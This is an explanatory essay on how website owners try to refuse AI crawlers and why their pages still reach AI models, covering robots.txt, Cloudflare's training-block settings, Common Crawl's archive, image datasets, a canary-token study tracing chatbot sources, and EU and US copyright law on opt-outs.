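Some publishers have stopped listing the crawlers they block and now list only those they allow. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time do this with AI bots. If site owners treat search crawlers the same way, a new search engine will have to be well known before sites admit it, but it can't become well known without pages to search.

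Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, doesn't give its search crawler a distinctive name because, it says, some sites let only Google crawl them. It promises not to crawl any page that is closed to Googlebot, so it isn't ignoring owners' wishes altogether. But an owner can't refuse Google and admit Brave. Brave's crawler also looks like an undeclared scraper in the site's log, so a defence against such scrapers may well catch it. Lists of approved names have therefore given a search engine with a published policy a reason to hide its identity, which makes user agents less useful to every site owner.

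Feed readers are easy to shut out by accident. They request a site's RSS feed periodically, usually with nobody watching. If the server sends back a challenge page, the subscriber sees no new posts and may assume that the author has stopped writing. Cloudflare counts feed readers as bots, in a separate category from AI crawlers. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules*, the company's July 2026 announcement of new controls, that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. To get a bot verified, its operator has to show that it identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. A commercial feed service will probably apply, but someone who runs a feed reader for herself on a spare computer probably won't. This is a serious problem for bloggers who recommend RSS as a way to keep readers without Google's help. They should exempt the feed's address from any challenge.

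Researchers lose material when sites refuse Common Crawl. Masnick notes that researchers have used its archive to study how misinformation spreads and how web technology has changed. Tori Noble, also writing for Techdirt, adds that journalists and watchdog groups use crawlers to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, though she accepts that AI bots can knock sites offline. A site owner who objects to AI training has a good reason to block the archive's crawler, CCBot, but can't let it in for research alone.

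Cloudflare can make this choice on an owner's behalf. When a customer disallows training, Cloudflare adds rules to the top of her robots.txt file that refuse CCBot along with GPTBot, according to its documentation page *robots.txt setting*. Suppose the radio-repair post's author already has a rule that allows CCBot everywhere. Under the robots.txt standard, her `Allow: /` should override Cloudflare's equally specific `Disallow: /`. But the same setting also blocks training crawlers on Cloudflare's network, so CCBot might still not reach her site. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that the company's three controls, for search, training and AI agents, cannot set a policy for each crawler. Customers who want one have to use a separate Cloudflare tool.

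### Losing search by refusing training

Cloudflare's customers can lose search by accident because Google, Microsoft and Apple each use one crawler for both search and training. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's control for training has had four settings, which Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes:

| Training setting | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot |
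|---|---|---|
| Allow | admitted | admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train | blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | blocked on those pages | blocked on those pages |
| Block | blocked everywhere | blocked everywhere |

An owner who wants to refuse training is likely to choose Cloudflare's "Block" setting, which also stops all three companies from crawling her site for search. Until September, Cloudflare's training block did not apply to the crawlers these companies use for both search and training, so a 2025 tutorial that recommends it now gives harmful advice.

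One site owner, quoted by Search Engine Journal, reported that with AI training set to "Block", Googlebot and Bingbot received error 403 when they tried to fetch the site's sitemap, the file that lists its pages for search engines. The error went away when the owner turned the block off. The owner thought the only choices were to accept training or risk losing their place in search results. "Disallow AI Training" now offers another option, although for these three crawlers it depends on the companies keeping their promise to honour the rule, and Microsoft does not plan to do so until early 2027.

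The damage could have been much wider. In July, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block the shared crawlers for every customer who blocked training, including those who had used its older one-click button. Customers could opt out beforehand, and Cloudflare said it would keep notifying them. According to Rijo, 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse training and under 1% refuse search, so nearly all the affected owners would have lost search crawling they wanted to keep. Cloudflare dropped the plan and converted the existing blocks to the milder setting.

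Robots.txt can cause a similar loss even without Cloudflare. Suppose an owner disallows Googlebot because she dislikes Google's AI answers. Apple says that its crawler follows the rules for Googlebot if the file doesn't mention Applebot, so her pages may also disappear from Apple's search features. Brave will stop crawling them too. Fox says that Claude uses Brave for web search, so her site may disappear from Claude's answers as well, even if her robots.txt allows Anthropic's crawlers. Fox also advises owners who are losing visibility to look for blocks they didn't set up, because a hosting company may have added one without telling them.

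### Masnick and Heer on the open web

Masnick and Nick Heer, a designer and developer, argued in September 2025 about whether such losses are a reason to stop putting up defences. Masnick accepts that site owners may reasonably block crawlers that gather training data, and says Techdirt doesn't mind being crawled as long as its servers stay up. He objects when owners also block a tool that reads one page at a person's request. He uses an AI editing tool to check his drafts against his sources, but it can't read articles from The New York Times or NBC. He sees no difference in principle between that tool and a browser.

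His larger argument is that defences meant to hurt large AI companies will protect them from competition by shutting out those with less money. Google, Microsoft and Meta can afford licensing deals and the staff to deal with complicated restrictions, but a researcher, an archive or a new company can't. He also expects sites that refuse AI tools to become harder to find as more people search with those tools.

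Heer replied in *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* that a web can be open and still restrict access. Many open protocols include ways to limit access, and robots.txt is an open standard for stating which crawlers may visit a site. He thinks people should be able to use any browser they like, but he doesn't think this freedom automatically extends to machines. He blames AI companies for the distrust because they took what they could find, including pirated books, without asking. A publisher cannot check that a page fetched for Masnick's editing tool won't end up in training data, so Heer concludes that "defensive action is the only control a publisher can assume right now."

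He shares some of Masnick's fears. He calls it a "horrible consequence" that a site owner who truly wants to avoid AI training would have to block the Internet Archive too, and he regrets that 404 Media now asks readers to log in because of scraping.

Later events mostly support Masnick's prediction about who keeps access. Under "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare admits the crawlers of three of the world's largest companies, while its template robots.txt file blocks Common Crawl. Brave hides its crawler's name because sites trust Google's crawler. Reddit, which both men discuss, refused the Internet Archive access while selling the same posts to Google. Heer agrees that Reddit did not act on principle.

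Masnick is less convincing about why sites put up defences. He describes a "knee-jerk, anti-AI stance", but kernel.org's administrators installed Anubis because scrapers were using up their processor time. He makes an exception for servers that are about to crash, which covers kernel.org and most of the open-source projects whose challenges annoy readers. He also wants sites to distinguish a person's request from a crawl, but they can't do that from the name ChatGPT-User alone.

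Heer explains well why publishers stopped trusting automated visitors, but his argument doesn't justify burdening other people, and the defences often fail to stop the scrapers that caused the distrust. Scrapers still get past Anubis on kernel.org every day, while a person using Tor at its safest setting can't open a commit page. Heer's distinction between people and machines is also hard to apply to feed readers and archiving tools, which are machines that do what a person asked. The cases support his view when a site is struggling to stay up, and Masnick's when a publisher shuts out an archive over unconfirmed scraping.

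### Relying on Cloudflare, or doing without it

Many independent site owners left platforms so that no company could change the terms on them. Some now send all their traffic through Cloudflare. Cloudflare's July plan was the kind of change they had hoped to escape, since it would have changed the meaning of a setting they had already chosen. Cloudflare also decides which bots count as verified, and it can see which pages each visitor opens.

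Leaving Cloudflare is much easier than leaving Reddit, though. A site owner keeps her domain, files and readers, and can point the domain at another server. But she loses Cloudflare's protection, which is a serious problem if scrapers were overwhelming her site before.

Cloudflare's size also gives site owners bargaining power that they lack individually. When it threatened in July to block Googlebot, Willison wondered whether it had enough influence to make Google stop using the same crawler for search and training. Google still uses one crawler for both, but in September Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft for sites to refuse training while staying in search. Cloudflare's pressure may have helped, although regulators and publishers were asking for the same thing.

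Losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth", would hurt a small operator such as a new search engine as much as a dishonest scraper. They admit that their plans for passing trust between services may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. Masnick thinks Cloudflare would run a tollbooth more honestly than most companies, but notes that such intermediaries have often become corrupt.

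Site owners who run their own defences choose whom to exempt. They can let in the Internet Archive or a friend's feed reader without waiting for Cloudflare to verify it. These defences can work well, at least at first. Gergely Nagy saw bot traffic fall by 94% after he installed iocaine, his decoy-page program, according to *Resisting the crawl*.

To run such a defence, a site owner needs control of her web server, which customers of shared hosts don't usually have, and enough skill to put another program in front of it. She has to write exceptions for feeds, archives and search crawlers, then check that they still work after each update. She also has to keep updating the defence because scrapers adapt, as they did at kernel.org. Just moving to her own server can take weeks, as it did for Matthias Ott.

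At a small blog host or cooperative, one administrator can maintain the exceptions for hundreds of writers. The writers still depend on someone else's decisions, but they can write to that person when a reader can't get in. A blog made of static files may not need a challenge at all, because the server does so little work to send each page.

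## How pages reach AI models despite a refusal

A site owner's refusal covers only later visits to her own site. Her text can still reach AI companies through copies that crawlers made earlier, reposts on other sites, and search engines that pass on what they have indexed. In experiments so far, training models without the sites that refuse has hardly changed their general ability, but it can remove particular subjects and writers from the training data.

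### Copies from before the refusal

Suppose that in December 2026 the writer of the radio-repair post tells Common Crawl not to crawl her site. The latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November and gathered 2.20 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If it picked up her post, that copy stays in the archive, along with any from earlier years. Common Crawl puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, so a crawl of that size adds less than 1%. Someone who builds a dataset next year can draw on well over a decade of pages collected before her refusal.

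Common Crawl leaves these copies in place even when an owner asks it to remove them. In November 2025, after The Atlantic accused the organisation of lying to publishers, its executive director wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that editing the files would break their integrity (Skrenta, 2025). Common Crawl instead filters the owner's pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A search for the site may then show "no captures" even though the files still contain its pages. Skrenta denies that this is deceptive, because the tools are for searching, not for confirming removals. But an ordinary site owner has no easy way to check whether the pages remain in the files.

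Large publishers have had little success with removal requests, and a hobbyist without a lawyer is unlikely to do better. The Atlantic found many New York Times articles in Common Crawl's archive long after the newspaper had asked for their removal, according to PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. In an April 2026 letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*, the News Media Alliance, a trade group, complained that some members had sent requests more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail". In June a second trade group demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members and delete what it had, according to Tobitt (2026) in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The group's lawyers wrote that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and later blamed technical costs and delays for not finishing,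 according to Search Engine Land.

Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has published a registry of every legal opt-out request it receives, to alert people who use the archive. A developer could use the registry to drop those sites from a dataset, but the News Media Alliance objects that the registry contains no instruction to do so. The registry lists only sites covered by a legal request. It includes the BBC, The Guardian and more than 900 news sites under a single entry, but not sites whose owners only added a line to robots.txt, as Common Crawl recommends.

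Even if an archive keeps a page permanently, developers can respect a later refusal by checking the site's current robots.txt before they train. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* with FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages from Common Crawl. They removed every site that, in January 2025, refused all crawlers or any of a dozen AI crawlers, and lost 8% of the text.

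### Reposts and quotations

Filtering by site misses copies of the same text elsewhere. Fan and colleagues searched a dataset for 50-word sequences from New York Times articles before and after filtering. Filtering removed the newspaper's own site, but the share of documents containing such a sequence fell by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. One remaining document was a Times article about a quantum computer that someone had republished on a personal site.

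Some of these matches are not leaks, because the same text also appears on other sites. In a similar search for text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, one match was a verse of Poe's "The Raven" quoted both in an answer there and on Wikiquote. Medical Xpress, a health news site that refuses AI crawlers, republishes material from universities, so the same text is freely available from its original source.

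Independent writers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a reader pastes the radio author's instructions into a Reddit thread, Google can get them under its contract with Reddit, regardless of her robots.txt. Her refusal also doesn't cover copies on other fediverse servers. She can't do much to stop this copying, and may not want to, because people on the independent web find each other's work largely through links and quotations.

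### A list that still points to the images

Image datasets often list the addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. CommonPool, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with text, lists 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, extracted from pages in Common Crawl. Anyone training on CommonPool must download the pictures from the servers that host them. By July 2025, people had downloaded the list over 2 million times.

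Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for signs that the owners objected. They used the entries with English captions from two smaller versions of the list, of 12.8 million and 128 million entries. Two people read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. They found that 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, mostly without mentioning AI. The 50 domains account for about 45% of the English entries, so around 27% of the English entries are confirmed to come from sites that prohibit scraping. The researchers did not check the other domains' terms.

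They also read the robots.txt files of the servers that hosted these images. In the smaller version, 1.13 million images were on servers whose files had rules for at least one crawler. For 48% of those images, the server refused GPTBot completely, and for 28% it refused Common Crawl's CCBot. But a program that downloads CommonPool uses neither name, so only the wildcard rules apply to it. Among images whose servers had wildcard rules, those rules closed the whole server for only 3.9%. A downloader could therefore obey robots.txt and still collect images from many servers that refuse AI crawlers by name.

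The list was made from Common Crawl, yet it includes many servers that refuse CCBot. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. If so, downloaders using the old list still visit sites that have since refused. Another explanation is that CCBot only had to read the page that displayed the picture, so if the picture was on a different server, that server's rule against CCBot never applied.

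Keeping pictures on a separate server causes artists another problem, because CommonPool records the address of the image but not of the page. Suppose an artist writes on her portfolio page that nobody may train on her drawings, and her hosting company stores the drawings under its own domain. The list then points to the company's domain and not to the page with her statement. Such hosting is common. Among images from the top 50 domains, 27% came from content delivery networks, which store files for other companies' sites, and 19% from website hosts such as Wix.

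A watermark on the image itself would stay on every copy, but developers can't reliably detect watermarks. Lee and colleagues looked through 955 random images from CommonPool and found watermarks on 106. The best of the four detection programs they tried missed about 40% of these, and half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

Artists have one advantage over writers whose work is in Common Crawl's text archive, because each new downloader has to fetch the picture from the server. If an artist deletes a picture or moves it to a new address, the entry stops working, though people who already downloaded the picture still have it. About a quarter of the English entries in the smaller version no longer led to a usable image.

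### Search engines that supply chatbots

An AI company can also get a page's text without sending a crawler to the site. To find out which crawlers supply which chatbots, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, showed each visitor a slightly different version of the same pages. They bought 20 domains and wrote sites about invented people and companies, leaving ten blanks on each site for details such as a home town or favourite food. The server filled the blanks with new values for each combination of user agent and network, and used the same values whenever that visitor returned. If only Googlebot received a page saying that Alice comes from New York, a chatbot that gives New York as her home town probably got the page through Googlebot.

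After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. A chatbot might hit on a planted value by luck, especially since an average site had 592 distinct visitors, each with its own set. The researchers therefore counted a match only if a chatbot returned at least two values that the same visitor had received. They could trace 18 of the chatbots:

| Visitor that received the text | Chatbots that returned it | Publicly known? |
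|---|---|---|
| the company's own declared crawler | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity | yes |
| Brave's search crawler | Claude, Venice, Vibe | yes |
| Google's search crawler | Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 | no |
| a program posing as an ordinary browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar | no |

Six chatbots from companies other than Google returned details that the researchers had shown only to Googlebot. The visits came from Google's own network, so the crawler was genuine. It is unclear how the text got from Google to the chatbots. The companies might pay for search results, buy them from a reseller or scrape the results pages.

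An owner can refuse PerplexityBot to keep her pages out of Perplexity's answers, but Perplexity may still get the text through Google. The researchers found no source for Step-3 other than Googlebot, so she has no AI crawler to refuse in that case. As Seiden and colleagues point out, she might have to leave the search index altogether, and few independent sites can do without it. Brave may be slightly easier to refuse. The company says it gives its crawler no distinctive name, but the researchers recorded visits from a "Bravebot" and found the text they had shown it in Brave's search results. An owner could try refusing that name, though she would also lose readers who come through Brave.

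The researchers next took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt to refuse all crawlers on the other ten. Over the following two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning details from both groups. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's assistant, stopped returning details from either group. Granite, Llama and Nova stopped returning details from the offline sites but still returned them from the sites that refused crawlers. Those three may fetch pages live and ignore robots.txt, but Seiden and colleagues caution that there could be other reasons.

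Two weeks is a short time for a search index to update, so the test doesn't show how long the old text would have lasted. A robots.txt refusal may delay this further, because a crawler that obeys it won't revisit the changed pages. The study was also small, and the researchers sent all their questions from one American university.

It mainly measured grounding, since the prompts told the chatbots to search the internet. Purchases of training data are harder to trace because a developer who buys a finished collection never appears in the site's log. Companies that gather pages for sale may be among the unidentified customers of the NetNut proxy service.

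### What a model loses

Fan and colleagues tested whether excluding refusing sites makes models worse. They trained one model on the full dataset and another on the filtered version. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the sites averaged 42.5% and the other averaged 42.8%, which is not a meaningful difference.

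The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, including those that had not refused. The average was 42.6%, and the model did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think reposts and other sources made up for the missing articles.

Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that did not refuse, and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from refusing medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline. With those pages, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a test of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding refusing news sites brought no consistent gain. But the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion, so the difference in results may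 partly reflect the amount of text.

To look for the loss of more specific knowledge, Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained on all the sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without the refusing sites answered 27.5%. The researchers count this as a loss of knowledge, but the gap is only 14 questions and could be chance. Guessing would score 25%, so neither model had much knowledge of the articles.

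This is the main limit of the study. GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 89.8% of the same questions without seeing the articles. Larger models retain far more of their training text, so they could lose more knowledge when a source disappears. Their developers also use far more text. The training mix for the open model Olmo 3, for example, is about 59 times the 100 billion tokens used in the main comparison. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with model size or as more sites refuse.

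Their results are still good evidence that a developer can respect refusals without making a small general-purpose model much worse. This weakens the argument that developers need to ignore robots.txt to build something useful. It also means a refusal puts little pressure on developers, especially if it comes from a single personal site.

### Which sources go missing

A model's average score can stay the same while its mix of sources changes. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Copies of the files in the Internet Archive show that the gap had widened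 since September 2023, when 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites refused one.

If developers obey these files and collect whatever remains, misinformation will make up a larger share of the news they gather. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) raise a similar concern about the whole web in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. They write that owners are more likely to hold back more valuable work, and that the most valuable work is usually human-made.

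But robots.txt files exaggerate the difference between reputable and misinformation sites in what crawlers can reach. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked the request. Under an older Anthropic name, 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites did. Developers also filter text for quality after collecting it, so text from a misinformation site that allows every crawler may still not be used to train a model. The researchers did not examine any training data or test any model, so their study shows a risk but doesn't establish that any model has been affected.

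Fan and colleagues found that filtering changed the overall mix little, but the shares of news and of science and technology fell, while the share of personal blogs rose. As professional publishers leave, personal blogs make up more of what models learn from. Some of those bloggers have no objection, but others may never have heard of robots.txt, as was true of most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed.

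General tests are poorly suited to detecting the loss of a small subject. If the radio author refuses, a model can still learn how to replace a capacitor from thousands of other pages. But if only five people have written about repairing a rare receiver and all five refuse, the model may be unable to give reliable advice on repairing it, even though its test scores won't change. The same applies to a dialect or a local history that only a few hobbyists write about. Reposts may preserve some of the facts, but usually without the authors' names or their way of explaining things.

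Some of those authors refuse for this reason. They would rather have the radio's owner find their site and perhaps write to them. People who only ask a chatbot are worse off, and they can't tell from its answer that the best sources are missing.

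## What legal force a refusal has

In the European Union, a site owner's refusal can make it unlawful for a commercial developer to copy her pages for AI training, if software can read the refusal. In the United States, a refusal has little legal force by itself, because copyright law permits some uses of a work even when its author objects. In either place, the owner of a small site would struggle to prove that a company had trained on her pages, and a lawsuit would probably cost far more than she could win.

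### The EU's right to opt out

Copyright gives authors control over copying, and a developer has to copy a page to train on it. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Companies may copy works for this purpose without asking or paying if they have lawful access, which they normally have to a page that anyone can open.

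The exception doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work and has done so "in an appropriate manner", which for a web page means in machine-readable form. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Courts have had difficulty with terms and conditions because lawyers write them for people to read, rather than machines.

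An owner who does nothing therefore permits mining. An owner who reserves their rights still can't stop research organisations from mining works for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception.

### A photographer against LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued the Hamburg non-profit LAION over one photograph. LAION publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions, which developers can use to train image generators. To build it, LAION took links from an older collection, downloaded each picture and used software to check whether the caption matched. One of those pictures was a watermarked photograph by Kneschke on a picture agency's website, whose terms forbade visitors to use "automated programs" to download or scrape its content.

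Hamburg's higher regional court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court found that LAION's check counted as text and data mining, and that the agency's terms were not a valid reservation of rights because they were not machine-readable.

The law firm CMS explains the court's reasoning in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. Kneschke could rely on the terms of the agency through which he sold his pictures, and their general ban on automated downloading covered data mining without having to mention it. But the court held that software must be able to extract a reservation's words from the page and interpret them as an instruction not to mine. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded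 the photograph. The court noted that generative AI systems able to understand such text only came out in late 2022.

The same sentence might therefore be a valid reservation against a crawler today. Relying on it would be unwise, because a developer could still argue that crawlers can't be expected to run a language model on every site's terms. An owner can avoid that argument by putting a rule in robots.txt.

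Kneschke would have lost even if his reservation had been valid, because the court also applied the research exception. It treated building the dataset as scientific research in itself, even though commercial companies could use the result. A non-profit can therefore lawfully collect material from sites that refuse and publish a list of what it found. A company that then downloads the pictures makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis for them. CMS cautions that the case might have gone differently if LAION had stored the pictures permanently or acted commercially.

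Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that morning. Its decision should come on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

Even a robots.txt file may not be enough if it names only particular crawlers. In October 2024 a court in Amsterdam rejected a claim by Dutch news publishers against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, partly because their files refused only certain AI crawlers, not HowardsHome's. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts two views of a reservation of rights from the Hamburg and Amsterdam courts, one as a declaration to people and the other as a protocol for machines. On the Amsterdam view, a list that omits a new crawler leaves a legal gap as well as a technical one. A wildcard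 rule would close the legal gap, and the shared training opt-out of October 2026 might too.

### What the AI Act adds

Copyright law is territorial, so a developer that trains a model in California can argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to the training. But Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights under the copyright directive, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. The Act's preamble says this requirement applies wherever the training took place.

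A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as the internet standard describes it, and to respect other machine-readable signals that a standards body has adopted or that are technically sound and widely used. The IETF's usage signals could qualify once the working group finishes them. The shared opt-out is only an individual draft, but it may soon be widely used. The promises cover crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf, but not ready-made datasets that others collected for their own purposes.

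Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed, as Cooper notes. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but must show their compliance in some other way.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Authors receive no money from the fines and can't make the Commission act on a complaint. These powers are better suited to a pattern of ignored refusals than to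 a single case involving one blog.

### Chatbot answers and the dolphins of Lake Balaton

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on generative AI. In its first case on the subject, Like Company, which owns a Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton, says that Google's chatbot Gemini reused the site's articles, including one about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary described a special 25-metre pool that the article did not mention.

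Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommends that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, since nothing indicated that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He still offers the view that the mining exception generally allows training, but warns that some of his remarks on such hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

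Szpunar is more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. In his view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), says a chatbot can infringe by getting around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or by reusing the article's wording or form so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly consent to such reuse when they put articles online for free. But Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not meet Szpunar's test for infringement.

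The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as still under deliberation. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had urged the court to be cautious because the facts were unclear.

A personal site would gain less than a newspaper if the judges agree with Szpunar. Like Company relies on a special right for press publishers, which covers regularly updated journalistic publications under a publisher's editorial control. The directive's preamble excludes most blogs. The writer of the radio-repair post would have to rely on ordinary copyright, which does not stop an AI assistant from repeating a fact such as which capacitor to buy.

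In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel objects that the opinion rests on 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, but he says no competition authority has found that they can. If news publishers have little power to refuse these companies, a hobbyist has even less.

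### Fair use without permission

American copyright law has no equivalent of the EU's reservation. A court decides whether copying was fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the work. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that a fair use needs no permission, so the author's refusal doesn't count against the user. The same reasoning applies to a refusal in robots.txt.

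Three district court decisions from 2025 show how judges have applied these factors to AI training:

| Case | What the company copied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | summaries of legal rulings, to build a competing legal search tool | not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | books, to train language models | training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
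| *Kadrey v. Meta* | books, to train language models | fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm |

The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that his ruling depended on the authors' weak evidence. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The judge in *Bartz* dismissed that worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will lead to competing books. Both judges refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for training as market harm. On that reasoning, posting a price for AI training does little to strengthen an owner's case.

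All three cases concerned material that was paywalled or sold as books. Someone who publishes a free web page can't claim lost sales. They could try to show that AI answers take away their readers, but they would have little evidence.

### A sign on the lawn

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other websites, tried to give robots.txt legal force through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This law forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. *Opinion and Order* (2025) recounts that Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of using GPTBot to copy articles from its sites despite their robots.txt files. Courthouse News reports that Ziff Davis also alleged that GPTBot visited some of the sites more often after the company blocked it.

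Judge Sidney Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's DMCA claim against OpenAI on 15 December 2025. Under the law, a measure controls access only if a visitor has to apply some information, process or treatment to get in. A crawler can open a page that robots.txt disallows just by "impertinently disregarding the request", a phrase quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* (Goldman). Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Ziff Davis then offered further allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, but Stein refused to let the company revive the claim (Stein 2025, *Opinion & Order*).

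The ruling is consistent with the technical standard, under which robots.txt doesn't control access either. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and plaintiffs in several other lawsuits make the same argument as Ziff Davis, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025). Goldman adds that the ruling leaves the most important questions about robots.txt open because it covers only one section of the DMCA. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, explains that Ziff Davis can continue with other claims, including that ChatGPT's answers infringe its copyright and that OpenAI deliberately removed copyright notices.

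Stein's reasoning suggests that a login or a proof-of-work challenge would have a better chance. Anubis, for example, requires a browser to complete a process, solving a puzzle, before it gets the page. But a scraper that solves the puzzle has done what the site asks of every visitor, so its operator could deny circumventing anything.

### Terms of service as a contract

An owner might also argue that a scraper broke a contract. Most sites with terms of service only link to them at the bottom of each page and treat anyone who keeps browsing as having agreed, which lawyers call "browsewrap". American courts are reluctant to enforce such terms unless the visitor knew about them or should have known.

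In *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), the legal scholar David Atkinson argues that an AI company has actual notice of a site's terms when its bot copies the page that contains them. If those terms forbid scraping or AI training, he thinks the company should be bound by them. He would exempt non-profits that mainly do scientific research.

His theory has practical appeal for small sites because the owner's server log may show when a named crawler fetched her terms. But if a bot fetches the terms last, the company running it had no notice of them when the bot took the other pages, so the contract could at most cover later visits. The company could also argue that nobody there ever read the terms. That is a weak excuse for a business that relies on machines to read the web, but contracts normally require both parties to agree, and a court may hesitate to treat a download as agreement.

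A harder obstacle is that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for this reason, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Courts have rejected contract claims on the same ground. The lyrics site Genius hid the words "red handed" in its transcriptions, in Morse code made of straight and curly apostrophes, which gave it evidence that Google was displaying them. Its terms prohibited such copying, but in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced its contract claim. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed a similar claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data.

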